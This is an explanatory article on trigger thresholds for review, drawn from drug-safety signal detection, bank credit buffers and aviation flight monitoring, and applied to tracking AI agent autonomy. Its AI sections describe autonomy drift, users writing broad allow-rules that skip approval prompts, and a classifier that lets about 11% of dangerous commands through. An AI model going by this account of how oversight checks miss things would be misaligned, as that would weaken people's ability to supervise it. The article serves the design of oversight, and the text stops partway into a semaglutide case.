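# Trigger thresholds in drug safety, finance and aviation, and their lessons for monitoring AI autonomy

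## What is a trigger threshold, and why might AI autonomy need one?

A trigger threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a set response is due, usually a review by a person. Drug regulators, bank regulators and airlines use such thresholds to decide in advance which changes in their data somebody has to look into, because most changes mean nothing. Companies that sell AI systems now have comparable records of how long their systems work unattended, how often a person approves or interrupts them, and what users allow them to do without asking. Whether those records need thresholds too, and how to set them, is still an open question.

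A household water meter can illustrate the main terms. The *indicator* is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because it seems to move before or with a harm, in this case the litres of water the house uses each day. The *baseline* is the normal level, say 400 litres for a family of four. The owner sets the *trigger threshold* at 600 litres. When daily use passes that level, a *review* follows, in which someone checks the cistern and the boiler and may decide to do nothing. If use rose only because two cousins were staying, the crossing was a *false alarm*. If a joint behind the bathroom wall leaks 100 litres a day, use stays below the threshold at 500 litres while the joists rot, which is a *miss*. When a leak does push use past 600 litres, the *lead time* is the interval between that day and the day the ceiling comes down, and an hour would be of little use to an owner who is at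 work.

Aviation has a formal version of the same idea. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. Its safety management manual, *Doc 9859* (2018), defines a trigger as a level of an indicator that "serves to initiate an action required", such as an evaluation, an adjustment or a remedial action. On its website, ICAO describes triggers as early warnings for decision makers and notes that its safety standard does not require one for every indicator.

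### Review, action and hard limit

ICAO's definition covers quite different responses. When a threshold for review is crossed, somebody must look into it, but the outcome is left open. A threshold for action is one at which a person or machine must do a particular thing, whatever a review might have found. In the house example, a valve might shut off the water when the flow passes 40 litres a minute. A hard limit is a value or event that the rules forbid outright, such as a mains pressure above what the pipes can bear.

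Factories that make medicines set separate limits for review and action. The trade glossary of Pharma Now defines an "alert limit" as a preset value that triggers review before control is lost, and an "action limit" as one that requires a documented response, "not merely a review". In the World Health Organization's wording, which the manufacturing-practice *Glossary of Terms* reproduces, crossing the alert limit warns that the factory may need to correct something before it reaches the action limit.

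Proposals for governing AI contain all of these. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) sketches a threshold for action. If a model's average toxicity score rises too high, the system blocks the release and restores the last good version before a safety lead signs off on the repair. *Policy Cards* (2025) offers a sample rule file for an AI agent that sorts patients by urgency. A clinical board reviews the agent's monitoring every 14 days, and detectors flag cases such as those where its confidence falls below 0.8. The file also sets hard limits on the agent's autonomy by treating three events as automatic failures, including the agent issuing a diagnosis or a prescription on its own.

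A review needs both a number and someone competent to interpret it. In the hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), senior clinicians and safety teams study data such as alert rates and clusters of cases in which doctors overrode the AI, and try to distinguish random variation from systematic change. Some of these reviews happen weekly or monthly, while others follow an incident, a software update or a sudden shift in performance. A trigger threshold sets in advance how large a shift must be to prompt a review.

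### How autonomy can drift

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys several scales of autonomy, including one by Feng and colleagues that ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a product's place on that scale independently of how capable its model is.

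So autonomy can rise for several reasons at once, with different people responsible for each. *Autonomy drift* is a rise in autonomy across product releases that nobody specifically decided on. One release lets an agent retry a failed step without asking. Another lets it run for longer. Users grow tired of a confirmation box and switch it off. Each change looks harmless to whoever makes it and adds little to the previous level of autonomy. The water meter example shows how a poorly chosen threshold can miss this kind of gradual rise. Suppose the owner sets the alarm at 50% above last month's average, and a leak grows by 20 litres a day every month. After two years the house uses 880 litres a day, more than double the original 400, and the alarm has never gone off.

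Aviation has a similar idea in Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, which ICAO teaches in its manual. Designers assume that equipment, training and procedures will work as intended. In daily use these fall slightly short, so people find workarounds, some of which bypass the system's protections. Snook holds that such drift is inevitable however careful the design. ICAO advises looking for it early, through audits, observation and indicators, because an organisation can intervene more easily near the start.

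User habits and product defaults changed together in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced, as a research preview, a mode in which a classifier checks each action in the user's place. At the time, Claude Code still asked by default for approval of every file change and every command, but users were already loosening this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps.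 Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that auto mode made the time between interruptions nine times longer than under the previous default.

Anthropic changed the default openly and after months of testing, so that step was a decision rather than drift. The spread of the allow-rules is closer to drift, because each user edited one settings file to suit one project, and no one chose that half of all users should stop seeing many of the prompts. *Drift* in the full sense would be the total change over a year of releases and habits, if nobody ever compared it with the starting point.

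Teams can also prevent drift by writing down how much autonomy they allow. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), the level of autonomy for each class of work is an explicit decision with a version history. The example team lets an agent install routine software patches alone but requires a human-approved plan for any change to the login system, and it revisits both settings after some months of results. A comparison of whole products could start from *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), which codes product documentation from May 2026 into an index of available autonomy. Template-based medical assistants score 0.338 on it, and robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks, scores 0.873. These scores cover only one point in time, but repeating the exercise every quarter with the same coding rules would turn the index into an *autonomy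 indicator*, a measure of how far a system acts without human direction or approval.

Most existing AI rules would miss this kind of change because they apply only after an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied a set of escalation criteria to ten real and structured cases and compared the results with current law. They found that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 treat incidents separately and so miss harm that accumulates. For example, the chatbot Grok was used to make sexual deepfakes at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole wave might rate 4 or 5. For continuous harms, they propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution. Autonomy drift is even harder to detect because there may be no harm to count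 while it happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one company's framework lists unexpected patterns of use after release as a key risk but defines no threshold at which the company would respond.

### Autonomy is not itself a harm

Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual agent actions on separate 1-to-10 scales for risk and autonomy. Routine checks that a computer system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk, one of the highest averages, and only 2.9 for autonomy. The scores are a model's estimates and are useful only for comparison, but they show that an action can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

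More autonomy can even accompany less harm. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the gap may be narrower among people guarding their own work. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that endless confirmation boxes do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

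Autonomy does change how an error leads to consequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, yet be unacceptable when its output is the final action and no person stands in between. A threshold for autonomy should therefore start a review of whether the checks around a system still suit it. A rule that forced a rollback whenever autonomy rose by a set amount would, in the case of Claude Code, have brought back the prompts that the testers clicked through.

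### Why a good rule can be wrong most of the time

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 product-quarters (a product-quarter is one AI product observed for three months) contain a real problem, such as a customer-service agent issuing refunds that nobody checks any more. A rule that catches 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 product-quarters would produce 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever problems are rare.

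| | Real problem | No real problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | 9 true alarms | about 50 false alarms | about 59 |
| Threshold not crossed | 1 miss | about 940 rightly left alone | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 or so alarms are real, about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of cases with a real problem, *s* the share of those the rule catches and *f* the share of sound cases it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. The share is low mainly because real problems are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 product-quarters had a problem, the same rule would give 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three would be real.

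Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how much a review costs and how much a missed problem costs. The rule leads to between six and seven reviews per problem found, which is worthwhile if a review takes an analyst two days and an undetected problem costs millions. A stricter threshold might catch 60% of the problems and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It would give 6 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 38% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 4 problems instead of 1. The looser rule catches 3 more problems but requires about 43 more reviews, or roughly 14 for each extra problem caught. If a missed problem costs more than 14 reviews, the looser rule is better, even though most of its alarms are false.

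This arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise a real problem as reliably at the fifty-ninth alarm as at the first, but they may not. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. False alarms wear out attention, and few are tolerable when each one interrupts urgent work. *Policy Cards* sets a target for its triage agent that clinicians judge 90% of escalations warranted. To match that in the example above while still catching 9 of the 10 problems, a rule could raise only one false alarm among the 990 sound cases.

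### The three older fields

Drug regulators monitor reports of suspected side effects to find harms that may have been too rare or too slow to appear in clinical trials. They look for *disproportionate reporting*, in which a side effect makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

Bank regulators watch for lending booms that could weaken the whole banking system. One measure they use is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, which is private credit as a percentage of national output, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. The gap helps them set the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks must hold when credit growth looks excessive and may use in a downturn. *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, tells regulators to apply judgement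 rather than follow the gap mechanically. A strict rule would have needed an indicator that never gave false signals, and the Committee wrote in an earlier proposal, quoted in *Crisis Aftermath*, that "this level of confidence will not be possible".

Airlines monitor the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. They look for *exceedances*, which are values outside a preset limit, such as too steep a bank angle. They also look for event rates above an *alert level* set from past data. They do this to avoid an accident whose causes were already visible in the data from flights that landed safely.

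A large stock of credit or a steep turn, like autonomy, is not harmful in itself, so these fields' experience with thresholds is relevant to AI. Four questions help us learn from that experience. What past events, if any, did people use to calibrate the threshold? Who had to carry out a review when the number crossed it? How soon did they have to do it? Did the review lead to a warning, a restriction, a change in training, or nothing?

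## How does drug-safety monitoring decide which reports need a closer look?

Once a medicine is on sale, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report any harm they suspect it of causing. These voluntary reports lead to more warnings of new side effects than any other source, according to *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of such reports. Its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts nearly 17.9 million individual cases in the database and almost 1.8 million reports and updates received during 2025. That is too many for staff to study one by one, so a computer sorts them into pairs of one drug and one event, such as a blood thinner and a ruptured spleen, and applies trigger thresholds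 to each pair.

The reports leave out everyone who took the drug and came to no harm. Twelve reports of liver injury could come from a thousand patients or from a million, and an unknown number of other injuries go unreported. *A pharmacovigilance approach for assessing the occurrence of suicide-related events*, a study of epilepsy drugs in Japan, could not calculate how often suicide-related events happened among patients taking the drugs because the number of those patients was unknown.

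Regulators therefore compare shares of reports. Suppose liver injury makes up 6% of the reports about one drug and 1.5% of the reports about all other drugs, which serve as the baseline. If sales of the drug double, its reports of every kind should roughly double too, so the share stays at 6%. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states the assumption that the other reports cover many different products, most of which do not cause the event, and so show how often it turns up among people taking any medicine.

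The share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction does not measure the risk of that reaction. Suppose two drugs have a million users each. One has 200 reports, of which 12 (6%) concern liver injury. The other has 4,000 reports, of which 120 (3%) concern liver injury. The second drug has ten times as many reported liver injuries per user, but they make up half as large a share of its reports.

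### The rule of 2001

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) turned the comparison into a simple rule in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They developed it on the United Kingdom's database of reports. The rule starts from four counts, listed in the table for the invented drug with 200 reports.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
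| This drug | *a* = 12 | *b* = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,500 | *d* = 98,500 | 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]. In this example, it is 6% divided by 1.5%, or 4. Evans and colleagues set three criteria: at least three reports of the event with the drug, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4.

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. If this drug resembled the others, about 3 of its 200 reports would concern liver injury, but 12 do. Chi-squared is about 27, so the pair meets all three criteria. Chance alone gives an unrelated pair a value of 4 or more less than one time in twenty, but that is weak protection in a large database. Among 100,000 unrelated pairs, about 2,000 would have a ratio above 1 and a chi-squared value above 4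 by chance.

The minimum count matters for a newer drug with only 20 reports, 2 of which concern liver injury. Its share is 10% and its ratio is 6.7, both higher than the first drug's, and chi-squared is nearly 10. The pair still fails because the rule requires at least three reports of the reaction. With only two, a different diagnosis from one doctor would have halved the ratio to 3.3.

Evans and colleagues called a pair that met the criteria a signal. The European Medicines Agency now calls such a pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Its *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) reserves "signal" for information that someone has judged likely enough to be real to justify checking it. Below, *flag* means a pair that has only crossed the statistical threshold.

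### How shrinkage tempers small counts

A minimum count is a crude fix for unreliable ratios, because it treats three reports the same whether 0.1 or 2.9 were expected by chance. Statisticians have developed more refined methods, most of which also start from the four counts.

One measure is the *reporting odds ratio* (ROR), which is *ad*/*bc*. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* credits it to Rothman and colleagues. The ROR is close to the PRR when the event makes up a small share of reports. Here it is 4.2 for the drug with 200 reports and 7.3 for the newer drug, which has 20. The lower end of the ROR's 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, is more useful than the ratio. When there are few reports, the interval is wide and its lower end falls well below the ratio. The lower bound is 2.3 for the drug with 200 reports and 1.7 for the drug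 with 20, so the newer drug ranks first by ratio but second by lower bound.

Shrinkage moves the ratio towards 1, and moves it most when there is little data. The *information component*, which Bate and colleagues introduced, compares the observed number of reports with the expected number on a logarithmic scale. A value of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. A simple and common version of the formula is log₂[(observed + ½) / (expected + ½)]. With 12 reports observed and 3 expected, adding the halves lowers the ratio only from 4 to 3.6. With 2 observed and 0.3 expected, it lowers the ratio from 6.7 to 3.1.

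| | 12 of 200 reports | 2 of 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports of the event | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Reporting odds ratio (95% interval) | 4.2 (2.3 to 7.5) | 7.3 (1.7 to 31) |
| Ratio after shrinkage | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Information component (lower bound) | 1.8 (0.9) | 1.6 (−0.9) |

The usual threshold for the information component is a lower bound above 0. The drug with 200 reports meets this threshold and the drug with 20 does not, even without a separate rule about the number of reports.

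DuMouchel's *empirical Bayes* method works similarly, but it uses the whole database to estimate how much such ratios usually vary. That estimate determines how much each ratio is shrunk, so the amount isn't fixed in advance. When *Mining Patients' Narratives* ran all four measures on patients' social media posts, the PRR and the ROR produced more flags than the two methods that use shrinkage.

### What the flags turned out to be

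Evans and colleagues tried their rule on the 15 drugs new to the British market that had attracted the most reports. From 1996 to 1998, it produced 481 flags. On examination, 70% of these were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation.

The 70% of flags that matched known side effects show that the rule was responding to something other than noise, since those side effects are real. But reviewers learned nothing from these flags, because the reactions were already in the leaflet, and somebody still had to recognise them and set them aside. About 82 flags remained to investigate, or five or six per drug over three years, which a small team could manage. The test did not measure how many real side effects the rule missed, and it used drugs with very many reports, which give a statistical rule the most data to work with.

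The 13% came from the choice of baseline. People who take a heart drug have heart trouble more often than people who take other medicines, even if the drug doesn't cause it. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tries to correct for this by calculating the ratio within a therapeutic area, so that a heart drug is compared with other heart drugs.

A harder test is whether statistics would have found new side effects sooner than regulators' existing methods. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) looked at 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. During that time, their official product information gained 532 side effects, 405 of which were on a list of medically important events. The researchers went back through the old reports to find when each pair of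 product and side effect would first have met the threshold of at least three reports and a lower confidence bound above 1 on the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

Of the 405 important reactions, the rule would have flagged 217 (53.6%) before the existing methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It would have flagged another 79 later than those methods, and would not have flagged the remaining 109 (26.9%) at any time in the study period.

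That head start is probably an upper limit on what patients would have gained. It leaves out the 188 reactions that the statistics flagged late or not at all. It also counts from the day the number crossed the threshold, when a reviewer might have found three reports with little detail and decided to wait for more. The researchers found a clear explanation for the rule's failure in 111 of the 188 cases, but not in the other 77.

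Reviewers would have had to evaluate 1,561 flags over the period, or 7.2 for every reaction caught early. About 14% of the evaluations would have led to an early catch, close to the 15% in the invented example of AI product-quarters. The study described the early warning as significant, but recommended using statistics alongside the established methods because statistics could not find every problem faster.

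A screen of voluntary reports cannot find a side effect that never appears in them, wherever the threshold is set. Candore and colleagues checked the side effects listed for medicines that the EU had authorised centrally, and found that 81% had never appeared in a voluntary EudraVigilance report for the drug concerned. The EMA's rule flagged about 11% of all the listed side effects, or a little over half of those that had been reported this way.

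### Choosing a threshold means choosing a workload

Statistical theory does not determine where the threshold should be. The European Medicines Agency's guideline describes the trade-off between false alarms and misses as a matter of staff time, because false alarms take up time that reviewers need for real signals.

The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of threshold. A European research consortium called PROTECT compared methods across several databases, and Candore (2016), in *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, shows the average results for 15 combinations of formula and threshold. No combination was both highly sensitive and highly precise. Changing the threshold affected the results more than changing the formula did, and the ROR could match any of the other methods if given a suitable threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*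 concludes from PROTECT's work that a regulator can pick the formula that is easiest to run and explain, then set the threshold by weighing how early it wants to know about a problem against how many flags it can examine.

Under most rules, raising the minimum ratio or the minimum number of reports can reduce the number of flags. Slattery and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio*, measured what is lost by raising each one. They applied a range of thresholds to the reports in EudraVigilance and compared the results with a set of known side effects. For each threshold, they measured how many of the known effects the screen would have detected, how much earlier an investigation could have started, and how many false flags the screen would have raised.

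Raising the threshold for the lower confidence bound cut false flags but also missed many real side effects. Raising the minimum number of reports cut false flags with a much smaller loss. Requiring five reports, instead of the three that the EMA then required, reduced false flags by 25% and lost 12% of the true signals that the screen had detected early.

A third invented drug has been on the market for many years and has 8,000 reports, of which 180 concern liver injury. That is 2.25%, against 1.5% for other drugs, so the ratio is only 1.5. The evidence is still strong, with 60 more reports than expected and a chi-squared value of about 27, the same as for the drug with 12 reports out of 200. A rule that requires a ratio of at least 2 will never flag this drug if the ratio stays at 1.5, however many reports arrive. A minimum count, by contrast, usually only delays a flag, because a pair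 with three reports this year may have five next year. According to the EMA's guideline, research shows that the ratio tends to be larger when epidemiological studies find a larger risk, so any threshold above 1 may miss a side effect that raises the risk only moderately. A moderate increase in a common and serious illness can harm more people than a large increase in a rare one.

Whether the trade-off that Slattery and colleagues found is worthwhile depends on the reaction. Suppose the screen produces about six false flags for each true early one, roughly the proportion in the EMA's validation study. For every 100 true early detections there are then about 600 false flags. Raising the threshold from three reports to five removes 150 of the false flags but loses 12 of the early detections, so it avoids 12 or 13 reviews for each early detection lost. Twelve reviews is little work for learning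 about liver failure two years sooner, but a lot for learning about a rash. Doctors, journals or later reports might still reveal the side effects behind those 12 detections.

Slattery and colleagues suggested making the change at first only for products with a well-established safety profile. Candore's figures support treating old and new drugs differently, because the share of flags that are real falls the longer a drug is on the market. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* gives several reasons for the decline. Reports become more numerous and varied, a wider range of patients takes the drug, some of them for unapproved purposes, and publicity affects what people report.

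Candore also reports results for both minimum counts in EudraVigilance, using the ROR. With a minimum of three reports, the screen flagged 40.6% of known side effects, and 11.0% of its flags were correct. With a minimum of five, it flagged 35.6%, and 15.3% of its flags were correct. By these figures, the stricter rule loses one in eight true detections and removes about 40% of the false flags, a better trade-off than the 25% in the earlier study.

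Percentages like these are hard to compare between studies. Candore found a sensitivity of around 40%, and Candore and colleagues later found 11% with a different selection of data and reference effects. The EMA's guideline therefore treats such figures as a way to compare methods within one database at one time. It advises every organisation to test its rule on the database it will use, and to repeat the test as the database's reports and products change.

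### The thresholds in use

Drug-safety monitors have never agreed on one set of thresholds. Deshpande, Gogolak and Weiss Smith (2010), in *Review of Published Threshold Criteria for Defining Signals of Disproportionate Reporting*, found 41 papers that stated a clear threshold. For the PRR alone, the papers used minimum values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and only some added the chi-squared test. Minimum report counts were most common with the PRR and the ROR, which do not shrink estimates based on few reports.

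Some researchers now combine the measures. *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations*, a study of American reports, flagged a drug only if it passed on all four. The PRR had to be at least 2, with a lower bound above 1, a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three cases. The lower bound of the ROR had to exceed 1, again with at least three cases. The lower bound had to exceed 0 for the information component and 2 for the empirical Bayes estimate. A combined rule can be no more sensitive than its strictest test, so it suits researchers who want a short list of well-supported suspects better than a regulator who is afraid of missing one. The study did not use ordinary statistical significance as its main criterion, because in a very large database even trivial differences become significant.

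The EMA's present statistical rule, as Candore and colleagues set it out, uses the ROR. The agency calculates the ratio separately for reports from Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. It flags a pair if, in at least one of these regions, all of the following hold:

- The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1.
- There are at least five cases, or at least three if the medicine is on the EU's list for additional monitoring.
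- The event is on the list of important medical events.

The EMA groups reports by region because people in different parts of the world take different drugs and report different things. A drug sold mainly in Japan is therefore compared with other Japanese reports. According to the EMA's guideline, this grouping improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases, but it may not do so in small ones, where the counts become too small. The agency also leaves lawsuit-related reports out of the calculation, although reviewers may still read them.

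The next table applies several of these rules to the three invented drugs. The results for the EMA's current rule hold if all the reports come from one region, liver injury is on the list of important events and none of the drugs is under additional monitoring.

| Rule | 12 of 200 reports | 2 of 20 reports | 180 of 8,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: 3 cases, PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
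| EMA validation study: 3 cases, lower bound of PRR above 1 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Information component: lower bound above 0 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| EMA now: 5 cases, lower bound of ROR above 1 | Flag | No flag | Flag |

All the rules agree on the two drugs with high ratios. They disagree on the old drug with a small but well-documented excess, which Evans and colleagues would not have flagged. If the 12 reports on the first drug came from four regions, three from each, the EMA's current rule would not flag that drug, because no region would have five cases.

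Besides ratios, the EMA uses a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines are known to cause and that it does not want to miss. It highlights these for its reviewers even when the ratio is unremarkable, and does the same with deaths linked to important medical events. In Candore's figures, among pairs that the five-case statistical rule had not flagged, 14.2% of those highlighted as designated events matched a known side effect, about as good a yield as the statistics gave. For fatal events the figure was 2.4%, or about 40 pairs to examine for each known side effect. The agency accepts that low yield because missing a fatal reaction could do serious harm. For children, it uses lower thresholds and looks for events that stand out more among children than among other patients.

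In a comparison from Candore's presentation, the new methods highlighted 74,707 pairs, 44% fewer than the 134,396 highlighted by the old ones. The number of signals that passed a reviewer's first check rose from three to seven. This is strong evidence that the workload fell, but three and seven are too few to prove that the new methods find more signals. The agency changed the formula, the regions, the minimum count and the clinical lists at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes helped.

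The number of flags also depends on how many reports come in, even if the drugs are as safe as before. Candore and colleagues measured this after the EU made companies and national authorities submit reports of non-serious reactions as well. Adding those reports raised the number of flags by 5.5%. When the researchers kept the same number of reports for each drug and each event but paired them at random, the flags still rose by 4.4%, so most of the increase could have come from volume alone. Adding the reports left the share of flags that matched known side effects at 13.6%, so reviewers had more flags to look at, but the average flag was no less reliable.

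Thresholds only help if someone applies them often enough. In 2025 the EMA's system produced 14,555 monitoring reports covering 2,799 active substances. About half of the reports were monthly, and the rest came every three or six months. A drug-event pair that crosses the threshold the day after a six-monthly report can wait almost half a year before a reviewer sees it. In December 2025 the agency began moving this work to new software, and its annual report describes the change as a replacement of tools and screens. A person still reviews the reports and decides whether a flag should become a drug-safety signal.

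## What happens after a drug-safety signal appears, and how well does it work?

When a drug-reaction pair crosses the statistical threshold, a reviewer reads the underlying reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) calls this step *validation* and lists what to weigh, including whether the reaction is already in the leaflet and whether several reports describe the same patient. In 2025, EMA staff checked 202,820 suspected pairs of duplicates. A case counts for more if the reaction began soon after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient took it again. A *validated signal* has enough evidence to justify further analysis, but not to prove that the drug caused the harm.

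The regulator that validated the signal enters it in a shared tracking database, and someone else then decides whether to *confirm* it. For medicines authorised across the whole EU, this is the rapporteur, the safety committee member responsible for the product. For other medicines, it is usually the country that leads monitoring of the substance. Either can decline if another procedure already covers the problem or the evidence is too weak.

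Confirmed signals go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA's safety committee. PRAC first decides whether each signal needs a full assessment, how quickly and in which procedure, a step called *prioritisation*. If PRAC needs more data, it usually asks the company that first developed the drug. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains that this company should hold the most complete safety records.

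| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rapporteur or lead country | 30 days from receiving the validated signal |
| Request for more data | EMA | 2 working days after the committee's decision |
| Reply | Company | Usually 2 months |
| Assessment of the reply | PRAC | Usually 60 days |
| Endorsement of a change to an EU-wide medicine | EMA's committee for human medicines | Its next meeting, 2 weeks after PRAC's |

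A validated signal takes about five months to assess if everyone uses the full time allowed. Waits between meetings add to this, as does a second round of data if the committee asks for one. The 30 days for confirmation start when the validated signal arrives, so they exclude any time the original flag waited to be read. If a company finds an urgent problem, it must tell regulators within three working days, and regulators can alert each other before the committee next meets.

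The committee may decide that routine monitoring is enough. It may also ask for a study, a change to the product's official information (its label) or a letter to doctors. Its most serious option is to recommend a *referral*, a formal review at EU level that can restrict a medicine or take it off the market.

### What changed for companies in 2025

Companies used to report signals to regulators under a pilot that began in February 2018. Those selling any of a limited list of substances had to screen EudraVigilance and notify regulators of the signals they validated. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 of these standalone notifications. They considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

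That is a poor result for signals that companies were supposed to have assessed fully before sending. But the channel got the harder cases. A company that was sure of a new risk could apply directly to change the label, and one with a periodic safety report due within six months could include the signal in that report.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466 ended the notifications in August 2025. It also extended the duty to monitor EudraVigilance to every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), companies should use the database alongside their other sources, as often as the product's risk warrants, and may choose at which step to bring it in. They now handle a validated signal through their own procedures, label applications and periodic reports, though the three-day route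 for urgent problems remains.

Mondaq's *Update to the pharmacovigilance legislative framework* notes that from February 2026 the regulation also requires regulators to consider "suspected" adverse reactions when monitoring the database, whereas the old text mentioned only adverse reactions. The 2017 guideline still describes the old notifications, and EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* lists the matching revision among its planned updates.

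### How the numbers narrow

The EMA publishes counts for most of these stages. The table combines its report for 2025 with EMA's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential signals that the EMA reviewed in detail | 1,254 | 1,201 |
| Of these, closed without validation | 953 | 894 |
| Kept under monitoring | 83 | 99 |
| Still under review | 179 | 175 |
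| Assessed by the committee | 39 | 33 |
| Further signals that national regulators validated | 32 | 27 |
| All signals that the committee assessed | 71 | 60 |
| Share of those leading to a label change | 45% | 43% |

Of the EMA's 1,201 potential signals, 33 (2.7%) reached the committee. The committee received 60 signals in total, but the other 27 came from national regulators, whose own first reviews are not included in the 1,201. If the EMA's 33 led to label changes as often as the rest, about 14 of the 1,201 led to a label change, or one in 85.

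Reviewers had already picked out the 1,201 for a detailed look, so these are not raw statistical flags either. Only 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, while 27% came from the scientific literature and 4% from other regulators.

So most suspicions come to nothing, as expected when regulators deliberately set a low threshold. This is manageable if the early steps take little staff time. Suppose a detailed review takes half a day of staff time and a committee assessment takes 30 days. The 1,201 reviews would then take about 600 days in total, less than the 990 days for the 33 assessments. A closed case is also not always a false alarm, because the evidence may become stronger later, or the reaction may be real and already on the label.

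The outcomes of the signals are better evidence of whether the threshold works than the steep narrowing, since 1,201 pairs picked at random would narrow even more. Of the 60 signals in 2025, 26 led to a label change, 12 to routine monitoring and one to a referral, while 21 were still open at the end of the year. Two-thirds of the 39 settled cases ended in new information for doctors and patients, but the open cases may turn out differently because harder questions take longer. The label changes ranged from minor ones, such as a note that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow, to serious ones, such as a warning about circulatory shock with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole.

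The EMA's detailed reviews fell 36%, from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 in 2025, while the share going on to the committee stayed at roughly 3%. If all the missing reviews had been of worthless suspicions, that share should have risen to nearly 5%. The figures can't show whether there were also fewer real problems or whether reviewers now miss some of them, because nobody counts the harms that never became a potential signal.

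### Semaglutide and sudden loss of sight

Semaglutide is the active ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION) is a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that causes sudden, usually painless and often permanent loss of vision. The first warning that the two might be linked came in the summer of 2023, when eye specialists at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a hospital in Boston, saw three patients with NAION in one week and realised that all three were taking semaglutide.

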